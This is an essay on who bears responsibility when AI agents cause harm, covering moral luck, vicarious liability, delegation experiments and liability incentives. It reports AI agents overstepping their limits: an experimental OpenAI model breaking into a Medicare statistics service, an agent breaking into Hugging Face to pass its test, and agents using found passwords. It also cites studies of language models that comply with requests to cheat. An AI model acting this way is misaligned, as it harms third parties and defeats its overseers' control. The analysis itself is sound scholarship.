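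Köhler would call this an accident. But most people would think badly of the agency if it told her that and hung up, so perhaps it owes her something even though nobody there is to blame.

### The lorry driver

In his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Because he is the one who did it, the driver will feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, which a passenger in the lorry will not. This feeling doesn't imply that he did wrong, as remorse would, but it makes him want to do something for the family, which an onlooker's sadness does not. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

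Susan Wolf later described a virtue she had no name for, that of taking responsibility for the results of one's actions, including results one couldn't control. She compared it to generosity. A guest with this virtue who breaks a vase despite being careful offers to replace it, and we think less of a guest who merely points out that he was careful.

When an AI agent does the harm, it is harder to say who corresponds to the driver. The clerk asked for space, the manager chose the agent and engineers trained it, but each is more like someone who sent the lorry out. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, thinks the real gap is here rather than in blame. The danger is that people stop experiencing what an AI system does as their own doing, and so feel no need to explain it or to expect anyone's anger.

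The agency can do much of what agent-regret would move a person to do. It can tell the tenant what happened, search for other copies and write to whoever is deciding her dispute to say that its software damaged the evidence. That letter might help her more than an apology. But if only a virtue requires these steps, she depends on the agency's good character, and if it does nothing, she can't complain that it denied her something it owed her.

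### Accepting the blame in advance

In a 2015 reply to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a firmer commitment. Before anyone used the weapon, a high-ranking person would freely agree to take the blame for whatever it did. Accepting this would be a condition of holding the office, and if nobody would accept it, nobody should use the weapon.

Being willing to take blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. A patient's consent makes an operation permissible, but a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's burglary does not become guilty of it. Champagne and Tonkens could answer that the officer, unlike the mother, approved the weapon. But her promise to take the blame doesn't affect whether approving it was reckless, and if it was, she was to blame even without the promise.

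A promise can create duties, though. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) separates three meanings of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. An executive who accepted fault for the tenant's photographs would be saying something false. She could still promise that the company will pay for such losses, and then make sure it does. She could even promise to resign. Lord Carrington resigned as Britain's foreign secretary when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the official inquiry later declined to blame the government for the invasion. His resignation was a sacrifice, and it made sense without a finding of guilt.

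On this reading the proposal is useful, but it leaves the duty optional. A developer that promises nothing would owe nothing.

### Closer than a bystander

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they aren't to blame for the harm those systems cause. This is a form of *vicarious responsibility*, or responsibility for what another agent or process does.

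The argument relies on what Goetze calls *moral entanglement*. Two agents are entangled when it is uncertain "where one's own agency ends and where another's begins" (*From Model Performance to Claim*, 2024). That paper applies the idea to scientists who publish results that others can't reproduce. Entanglement comes in degrees. Parents are more entangled with a toddler who misbehaves than citizens are with a state that does wrong, so parents have a stronger duty to step in.

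This explains a difference between the developer and a rival AI company that agent-regret leaves vague. The rival could compensate the tenant just as easily, and doing so would be kind, but nobody would think it had to. The developer's position is different because it shaped what the agent treats as a harmless change to a file. A volunteer who wrote one small part of the compression software is somewhere between the two.

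Uncertainty seems a poor basis for the duty, however. If researchers learned to read a model well enough to tell exactly which dispositions came from its developer, the uncertainty would disappear, but the developer would hardly owe the tenant less. The duty more plausibly comes from having formed the agent's dispositions and being able to keep changing them. That gives the developer a strong reason to repair the compression method, but a weaker reason to pay for the deposit, because changing the agent won't bring it back.

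### A frolic of his own

Courts have long made employers pay for harm their employees do, even when the employer chose and supervised them carefully. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked a man down in Bishopsgate Street in London. The owner's witnesses swore that his cart never went into that part of town. Baron Parke told the jury that the owner was liable if his servants had made a detour while on his business, even against his implied orders, but not if the driver was "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man.

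An express ban doesn't necessarily protect the employer either. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses, and one of them pulled across a rival's path. The company was liable if he did it to win business for his employer. In 1907 the jurist John Salmond wrote that an employer is liable for an unauthorised way of doing authorised work, but not for an act outside the work. British courts now ask whether the wrong was closely enough connected with the job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company.

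If courts treated AI agents like employees, most harmful intermediate goals would count as detours, which are still part of the employer's business. A step five levels down would qualify if the chain led back to the assigned task. The step could even be useless, since a bus driver who obstructs a rival is trying to do his job even if he loses passengers by it. So an agent that broke into Hugging Face to learn how to pass its test would have been on OpenAI's business. One that joined in to help other agents looks more like an employee on a frolic, which is outside the employer's business. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh could be either, depending on whether it was meant to get the code accepted or to retaliate.

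But the exception for frolics makes less sense for a machine. Employees have private lives that an employer has no right to direct, and a victim can sue them for what they do in that part of their lives. An AI agent has no private life and usually no money to compensate a victim. If it pursues a goal that serves no task, the goal probably came from its training or from an outsider. That is a reason to look to the developer or the outsider instead of the operator, but not to excuse everyone.

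The comparison is also limited because an employer normally pays only when an employee has done something wrong. To apply the rule to an AI agent, a court would have to ask whether a person who took the same step would have been at fault. Someone who broke into a company's servers would be at fault, but someone who compressed photographs by a well-tested method would not, so the tenant would still get no compensation.

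### Paying for a risk one profits from

She would be paid under *strict liability*, which requires someone to pay for a harm whether or not anyone was at fault. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. He hadn't been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had gathered something dangerous on his land for his own purposes and it had escaped.

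The moral case for such a rule is that whoever profits from a risk should bear its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thousand letting agencies each save £3,000 a year by using an AI agent, and that each year the agent at ten of them causes a tenant to lose £2,000 through nobody's fault. The agencies gain £3 million and the ten tenants lose £20,000. Split equally, those losses come to £20 per agency. If the agencies pay nothing, ten unlucky tenants bear the cost of a saving that went to others. Requiring the agencies to pay treats the £20 as a cost of using the agent and doesn't accuse them of anything.

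One objection is that tenants may profit too, through lower fees, but all the tenants would share that benefit while only ten would bear the loss. A harder objection is that the principle covers far too much. A florist with a careful van driver also profits from a risk, but in England a pedestrian whom the driver hits without fault usually can't make the florist pay. In 1972 the American legal scholar George Fletcher suggested a narrower principle, under which people should pay for harm from a risk they impose on others who don't impose a similar risk on them. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but the tenant poses no risk to the agency like the one its agent poses to her.

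Neither principle settles how a developer and an operator should split the cost when both profit. Under existing law, that question doesn't always arise. California's section 1714.46, for example, removes a defence but doesn't make anyone pay for a loss that is nobody's fault. Whether strict liability would also make firms more careful is a separate question about incentives.

### The wish to punish

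A victim may want punishment rather than money. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher John Danaher described a *retribution gap*, which occurs when people want to punish someone for a harm done by a machine but nobody deserves punishment. As Khomkhunsorn explains, Danaher sees a mismatch between a strong human inclination to punish and the retributive principle that people should get what they deserve, "nothing more or less". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's proof that responsibility gaps are impossible doesn't affect this claim, which requires only that people really want punishment. Danaher worried that people would look for scapegoats, or lose trust in a legal system that kept finding nobody to convict.

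*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that such a gap need not be a moral problem. Punishment is meant to prevent repeats and affirm that the victim matters. A programmer can prevent a repeat by correcting the system, and people can honour a dead soldier with a funeral without finding anyone to punish. Both points seem right, as long as someone has the duty to correct the system. They help less with Danaher's worry, because a funeral may do justice to the dead and still leave the family furious, and an angry public can find a scapegoat whether or not it has good reason to want one.

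By 2022 Danaher was arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome, namely those that arise in tragic choices. In a tragic choice every option wrongs or fails somebody, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Letting a machine decide spares people from making a choice that may leave them with years of guilt and a family's anger.

This is humane, but somebody must still decide which patients the machine will prioritise. That choice is also tragic, though it may be easier to make in a meeting than at a bedside. The argument would also excuse few harmful intermediate goals, because the agent usually had a harmless option, even if that was only to stop and report that it couldn't do the task.

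### The Medicare portal

An agent that could have stopped in this way broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account. During internal training and evaluation, an experimental model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of the statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It was still looking for the same answer, so by the test in *Joel v Morison* this was a detour and not a frolic. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

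It is less clear whether the break-in was anybody's fault. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and called the breaches accidental, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. No person intended them, but people can cause accidents by being careless. The model was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and in late May staff had seen other agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and says its current monitoring would have caught the activity. These measures show what was possible, but not that a careful company would have had them in place by June. The task was also harmless, and a company would not obviously expect a search for published health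 statistics to lead to hacking.

The response is much easier to judge. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent.

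Kwon gave two reasons for the delay and the choice of address. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He accepted that neither reason was good enough. Wanting more facts is reasonable, since early reports can be wrong, but OpenAI's email came after four weeks and still seems to have been wrong. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

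OpenAI's people caused that delay directly, not through an agent's intermediate goal. They knew about the break-in and could have written on any day in those four weeks, when somebody else might still have been able to exploit the weakness the model had found. They easily meet both the control and knowledge conditions for the delay, whatever one concludes about June. Similarly, a lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own must still stop and call an ambulance, and he is to blame if he drives on.

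OpenAI also treats the two separately. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledges the unauthorised access and adds that it should have responded better. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken any law, though a taskforce had yet to check. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting, and that it had told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another hack a week earlier.

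## How delegation changes conduct and blame: the experiments

Some harm done through an AI agent is nobody's fault, but some may happen because people behave worse when they can let a machine choose the means. They may ask for things they wouldn't do themselves, and others may blame them less for the result. Economists and psychologists have tested both possibilities, first with human delegates and more recently with machines.

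### Rolling a die through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one US cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

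In the first study, 597 Americans either reported die rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it, in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 2. Others chose one of three sets of example data for the program to learn from. Past reports were honest in one set, sometimes inflated in another and always sixes in the third. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Their results were almost the same as those of the people who delegated in the first study.

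| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training data | About 50% |
| By setting a broad goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as cheats. Participants have to spell out the lie when they write a rule, but not when they turn a dial.

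The dial matters most for intermediate goals because, of the three methods, it is the most like assigning a goal to an AI agent. The participant chose how much profit to aim for, and the program then altered random rolls until the total reached the target. Participants did not have to say which rolls to misreport, or even tell the program to misreport any. But anyone who thought about it would have realised that misreporting was the only way to earn more than the actual rolls would pay. A participant who knew this intended the lie as much as one who wrote it as a rule, and is just as much to blame.

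An operator who tells an AI agent to increase profits is in a different position, because there are usually honest ways to do it. So the experiment doesn't show that people who set broad goals generally want them pursued dishonestly. The researchers had also built the program to inflate the rolls, so it wasn't choosing between honest and dishonest means.

The 15% figure is better evidence that few people insisted on accuracy than that 85% set out to cheat. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. A random choice among the three sets of training data would have been honest a third of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of the honesty rates, but random settings would have raised those numbers too. The result is still worrying, because an operator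 can let an agent do harm simply by not ruling it out.

### Asking people and machines to cheat

Most people instruct current AI agents in words, not with a dial. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, a similar share to that under explicit rules. Independent raters judged that 40% did. Participants asked for no more cheating from the language model than from the human agent.

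The agents differed much more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as agents and paid them for following their instructions. They also gave the instructions to GPT-4 and later to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly all human and AI agents obeyed requests to be honest. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although refusing cost them money. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests and the other three models with 98%. Giving models the instructions written for people, and people those written for models, made little difference.

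A fourth study used a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. In this study they did ask machines to cheat slightly more than human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%. The models complied with roughly 60% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents complied with about 25% to 40% across the two tasks.

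Reminders about honesty reduced the models' compliance, but in the die task every model except GPT-4 still complied most of the time after a general reminder. The most effective message was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. Such a ban is hard to apply to intermediate goals, because whoever writes it has to know beforehand which harmful step to forbid.

All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. The sums were also tiny. And a model that obeys an explicit request to cheat hasn't set itself a harmful goal, so these compliance rates are weak evidence of how often an agent will come up with cheating on its own. They do suggest that replacing an employee with a machine can remove a safeguard, because the employee might have refused.

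### Hiring someone to be selfish

People used delegates to avoid unpleasant choices long before there were AI agents. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, these participants tended to choose the agents who would give away least. When Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent by its past reports of die rolls, participants also preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

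In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied how people respond when someone else delegates a decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. The first player could choose a fair split, with 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the first two players and 1 point each to the other two. In some versions, the first player could instead pass the choice to the second. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group. The main version had 144 participants. In another, with 132, the first player could pass the choice to a computerised die that would pick the unfair split 40% of the time.

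| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated and the second chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person cut the first player's punishment by more than two thirds. First players seem to have expected this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, but 56% did when somebody could. Delegating also earned them the most. In a ten-round version, punishers did not become harsher toward those who delegated.

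Much of this shift is reasonable, because the second player could have chosen the fair split. But 40% of second players given the choice were unfair, which made them exactly as risky as the die. First players who left the choice to the die lost more than twice as many points as those who left it to a person, though the risk to other people's money was the same. The punishers didn't know how risky a human delegate was, and may have expected people to choose fairly more often. They also had only seven points to divide between the players, so they couldn't punish both heavily even if they thought both were fully to blame.

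Oexl and Zachary Grossman tested whether delegation shifts blame even when the delegate has no real power. In their experiment, with 236 participants in California, a first player who delegated left the intermediary to choose between two equally unfair options, which differed only in which of two recipients got $2 and which got nothing. When the first player delegated, her average punishment fell from $2.58 to $1.92, while the intermediary's rose from $0.95 to $1.72. The intermediary could not have prevented the unfairness, which makes her a small-scale moral crumple zone. In another version, the intermediary could only press a button to start a random draw. Her punishment hardly changed, from $1.06 to $1.20, while the first player's still fell, from $2.17 to $1.64. However, only 32 recipients judged this version, and the evidence for the drop is weaker.

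Using a go-between doesn't always reduce punishment. In *Shifting Blame* (2018), a spokesperson announced the unfair decision, and recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily when there was room to shift blame. Spokespersons tended to express regret instead of giving reasons, and recipients seem to have taken this as an attempt to dodge responsibility. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability*, objects that experiments of this kind measure blameworthy conduct only indirectly, through unequal divisions of money. Keeping 9 points out of 20 is selfish, but much less serious than hacking a bank.

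Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. In a *collective-risk* game, players contribute money towards a shared target, and if the group misses it they may all lose what they kept. Unlike in the die task, a selfish player therefore also risks her own money. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) found that about 87% of groups reached the target when players delegated to artificial agents, compared with 50% in an earlier experiment. Players couldn't change their agent during the game, which may have stopped them from cutting their contributions halfway through. Even so, 80% of the human players in failed groups thought that people had contributed more than the artificial agents, although the agents had contributed slightly more.

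### When the delegate is an AI agent

*Hiding Behind Machines*, by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. The die, by contrast, protected its user from blame less than a human delegate did. Perhaps participants saw the machine as making a decision, which a die can't do.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story much like Krook's pyramid scheme. A user wants money, and an AI system gets it by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three versions and rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so a participant could blame both fully.

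| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

The drop in blame from 87 to 50 is easy to defend, because the second user did not ask for the crime and may not have expected it. It is stranger that the user got no less blame when the AI system also invented the goal. Participants may have blamed the user simply for starting the system, so that it mattered little to them who set the goal. When the roles were reversed and an AI system told a person to make money, the person who chose to hack got a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that made the same choice.

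In another of their studies, the developer had failed to run security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI system, even though the developer was further from the crime. Adding the developer to the story barely affected the AI system's ratings but lowered the user's, even though the user in this version was more careless than before, having also left the system unsupervised. A participant might defend the lower ratings by saying that users are entitled to assume a product has passed its tests. But a participant who merely thought that the developer's fault left less blame for the user was committing the pie fallacy.

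Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving AI systems, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Only 36% gave the system any fault in either case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

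In one case an AI system leaked a confidential manuscript, and three participants began with identical answers: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. When the company's AI system was excluded, one participant moved its whole share to the company. Another increased everyone else's share in proportion. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell.

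In 73% of the 97 judgements that had given the AI system some fault, part of that fault went to the victim, the user or both, rather than all of it going to the company. In most of these cases, participants may only have been rescaling. But in 27% of the judgements where the comparison was possible, the victim or user ended up with more fault than rescaling would explain. That is hard to justify, since participants had learned something about the law but nothing new about the victim. Some may have changed their minds on a second look, which the study can't rule out because it had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI system still included.

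The two studies disagree about how much people blame the AI system, partly because they asked different questions. Carro and Lagnado asked about blame for a deliberate crime, while Nguyen and colleagues trained participants to look for a lack of care and then asked about legal fault for accidents. Nguyen and colleagues' participants could also assign points of fault to the system only by taking them from someone else. Nguyen and colleagues treated the developer and the deploying company as one party, and Carro and Lagnado's story has no separate operator, so neither study can show how people divide blame between the firm that trained an agent and the firm that gave it access.

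Studies disagree more sharply about whether blaming the AI system protects the company that made it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* found no shift in blame away from the company. But *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* found that describing AI systems as agents led people to hold the companies behind them less responsible for their mistakes. If that is right, a company could reduce the blame it receives, though not the blame it deserves, by rewording a press release. *Rethinking personhood and agency* also distinguishes what people attribute to AI systems from what they should attribute to them, and warns that people may excuse harm by saying that "the system decided".

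### Chains with more than one delegate

Nearly all these experiments put a single delegate between the person and the outcome. Another study by Carro and Lagnado, with 160 participants, comes closest to testing a longer chain. It split the AI system in the hacking story into a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, her blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system. The model received 70 and the tool 79. When the user had asked for the hacking, splitting the system produced no such reduction in her blame.

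If the drop from 50 to 28 is real, participants were wrong to blame the user less. She gave the same instruction in both stories, and the number of programs that handled it didn't change what she could control or foresee. But the 50 came from a separate study with younger participants, who were 38 on average instead of 45. The longer story also described the theft more fully, including how the tool retrieved people's login details, which may have drawn attention away from the user.

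None of these studies randomly assigned people to chains of different lengths while keeping the instruction, the risk and the harm the same, and none tested whether people ask for worse things when the chain is longer. Köbis and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that they do, since participants cheated more when they could give vaguer instructions, but there was only one step between the dial participants set and the lie.

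## Incentives for developers and operators

A company that expects to escape blame for harm its AI agent causes has less reason to prevent that harm. Even a company that expects plenty of blame may do too little, because a manager has to decide whether to pay for another month of testing before any harm has occurred. If the testing costs more than the company stands to lose, a conscientious manager may still pay for it, but her company then has to compete with companies that don't.

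Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is about to release an AI agent that settles accounts between businesses. The agent sometimes gets past an obstacle by using passwords it comes across. It might log in to a supplier's system that way to correct an invoice, and corrupt the supplier's records at a cost of $10 million. The chance of this over the product's life is 5%, and $200,000 worth of tests and retraining would cut it to 2%. The expected harm (its probability times its size) would fall from $500,000 to $200,000. The developer ought to do the tests and retraining, because they would prevent $300,000 of expected harm for $200,000.

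Whether it does depends on how much of that $300,000 it would otherwise have had to pay.

| What the developer would have to pay | Expected payments without care | Expected payments with care | Saved by spending $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Half the loss, because the agent chose the step | $250,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| At most $4 million, because it has no more | $200,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
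| The whole loss, but only in the 60% of cases traced to it | $300,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |

A developer gains by taking care only if it faces the whole loss. If a developer has only $4 million and victims trace the harm to it 60% of the time, taking care saves it just $72,000.

A court that halves the damages because the AI agent chose the harmful step is giving an *autonomy discount*. Courts should not give this discount, and California has partly ruled it out by barring the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. Courts can refuse it without deciding whether the AI is a moral agent, because they only need to consider what would make $200,000 of testing worth paying for.

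*The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 paper by the economist Steven Shavell, describes the problem with firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance for the full $10 million can solve it, but only if the insurer can check whether the developer ran the tests. Such an insurer would charge about $500,000 without the tests and $200,000 with them, plus its own costs, so the developer would save $300,000 by running them. An insurer that can't check has to charge the same either way. Running the tests then saves the developer nothing, whereas an uninsured developer would at least have its own $4 million at stake.

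If victims trace the harm to the developer only 60% of the time, a court can divide the $10 million in damages by 0.6, raising them to about $16.7 million. The developer then pays $10 million on average per harm, so care again saves it $300,000. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell defended this use of punitive damages in 1998. Raising damages doesn't help when a developer has only $4 million and can't pay even the original amount, so such a firm would also need the insurance.

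### Negligence and strict liability

The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that standard the developer has to run the tests, because they cost $200,000 and would prevent $300,000 in expected harm.

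A negligence rule can give the developer an even stronger reason to take care. A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, even if the harm happens anyway, while a careless one expects to pay $500,000. An autonomy discount would lower that to $250,000, which is still enough to make the developer take care. But this depends on courts making a careless developer pay for every such harm, including the two in five that the tests would not have prevented. If courts could identify and excuse those, a careless developer would expect to pay $300,000 before the discount, and the discount would make carelessness worthwhile again.

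Courts applying a negligence rule also have to know what the developer did and what else it could have done. They can see whether it required approval for payments or ran a standard set of tests, but it is much harder to see whether its engineers looked closely at what the training was rewarding. A developer may therefore put too much effort into precautions that courts can easily see and too little into the rest. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so a court would have to judge the quality of the monitor rather than only check whether someone was watching.

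Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. The developer, which knows its own business best, decides which precautions are worth paying for.

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) identifies another difference, in how much of a risky activity people undertake. Suppose the accounts agent would earn the developer $350,000 before any spending on care. Under negligence, the developer spends $200,000 on care, owes nothing for the remaining harm and keeps $150,000. But the agent still imposes $200,000 of expected harm on other people, so if nobody else benefits, releasing it causes a net loss of $50,000. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss itself and would not release the agent.

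For AI agents, the amount of activity includes how many of them a company runs, for how long and with how much access. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether someone drove carefully and seldom ask whether she needed to make the trip. They are likewise likely to ask whether an operator supervised its agents properly, not whether it needed to run a thousand of them all night. Overlooking the amount of activity matters more when goal hierarchies are deeper, because even a carefully supervised agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer task.

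Under strict liability, the supplier has less reason to change its passwords if it can expect full compensation. To address this weakness, Shavell proposes reducing or removing the developer's liability when the victim was also careless.

### Splitting one loss between two firms

Now suppose the operator can also reduce the risk by restricting which systems the agent may log in to. This costs $60,000 and lowers the probability of harm by one percentage point whatever the developer does, which prevents $100,000 of expected harm. The developer's precaution and the operator's are both worth their cost, and together they would lower the probability from 5% to 1%.

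If the law splits the $10 million equally, neither firm takes its precaution, because each would pay the full cost and get only half the benefit. The developer would spend $200,000 to save itself $150,000, and the operator would spend $60,000 to save itself $50,000.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proves a general version of this. He considers a team whose members share everything they produce and whose individual efforts nobody can observe. No way of dividing the product gives every member the right incentive, because each would need to receive the full value of what her effort adds, and the shares can't add up to more than the whole. The same holds for a loss. For both firms to have the right incentive, each would have to lose $10 million when the harm occurs, although the victim loses only $10 million.

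Holmström's solution is to have the firms pay more in total than the victim receives, with the difference going to an outsider. For example, the firms could pay $20 million, with half going to the victim and half to the state. But they would then have a joint reason to settle with the victim and report nothing, since that would save them up to $10 million.

A contract that makes the customer, here the operator, "solely responsible" goes further than an equal split, because the operator bears the whole loss. This can weaken the developer's incentive to test, since operators can seldom tell how well a developer tested its product, and the victim, who has the most at stake, is not part of the bargain. If operators could tell, one that bears the loss should be willing to pay up to $300,000 more for an agent whose developer ran the tests, and the developer would run them to win the sale.

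In *Liability for Robots II* (2022), Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi propose a rule called *manufacturer residual liability*. Operators and victims pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents that nobody's negligence caused. In the example, an operator that leaves the agent's access unrestricted is negligent and expects to pay at least $200,000, so it spends the $60,000. The developer, as the manufacturer, then expects to pay for any remaining harm. Taking care cuts the probability of harm from 4% to 1% and saves the developer the full $300,000, so it takes care too.

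This avoids Holmström's result because the court examines what the operator did instead of only dividing the loss. The rule also affects how much people use these agents. The developer has to recover its remaining $100,000 of expected payments through its price, so operators that gain little from the agent won't buy it. For that to work well, the price should rise with use, because a flat subscription charges a firm that runs the agent once a week the same as one that runs it constantly.

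The rule would also compensate the people least likely to win a negligence claim, such as the tenant from whose photographs a well-tested compression method removed a stain. Its weak point is the operator's standard of care, because if courts expect operators to foresee every odd intermediate goal, the developer will blame the operator in each case and seldom pay. Courts could avoid this by requiring only precautions that work against unforeseen goals, such as narrow permissions and backups.

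### Too much deterrence

Liability can also deter worthwhile activities. Suppose the accounts agent, besides earning its developer $350,000, would save its customers $100,000 more than they pay for it. The total benefit is $450,000, against $400,000 for the care and the remaining harm, so the developer ought to release the agent. Under strict liability the developer wouldn't release it, because it would bear the full $400,000 and receive only $350,000.

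In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers of childhood vaccines out of the United States market, even though vaccinating a child also protects others who pay nothing for it. In 1986 Congress set up a no-fault scheme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children and shields manufacturers from most suits. A similar scheme could be set up for AI agents, but a flat tax gives no manufacturer a reason to be more careful than its rivals. Vaccines also go through years of trials before anyone sells them.

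Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 to let people sue over AI systems as defective products. Durbin expects the threat of lawsuits to force companies to design with safety in mind, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

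Liability is supposed to stop releases that do more harm than good, so a critic who says it would also stop worthwhile ones needs to show more than higher costs. The critic needs to show that companies would pay for more harm than they cause, or that many of the benefits go to people who don't pay for them. The second seems plausible for basic research and less so for an agent that settles invoices.

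### Developers who cannot supervise

A developer that releases a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, lets anyone copy the model, change it and run it on their own machines. The developer then can't watch what the copies do or withdraw them. If it doesn't charge for the model, it also can't recover the cost of liability through the price. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that AI companies say open models make responsibility harder to assign. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes a congressional panel at which experts identified models modified by several parties as a hard case.

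If the developer of the accounts agent publishes its weights, and half of the people who run it retrain it in ways that undo the $200,000 of care, that care prevents only $150,000 of expected harm. It is then not worth its cost, even to society as a whole. Making the developer liable for every copy would lead to fewer releases, or to releases through companies with no money, rather than to more testing.

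These developers still bear some responsibility, because they choose what to reward in training, what to test and whether to publish. Publishing deserves particular care because they can't reverse it. A sensible rule would hold them responsible for precautions that keep working in ordinary use, and hold anyone who removes a safeguard responsible for doing so. But if that person is anonymous or can't pay, the victim bears the loss.

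### Harms that no firm could pay for

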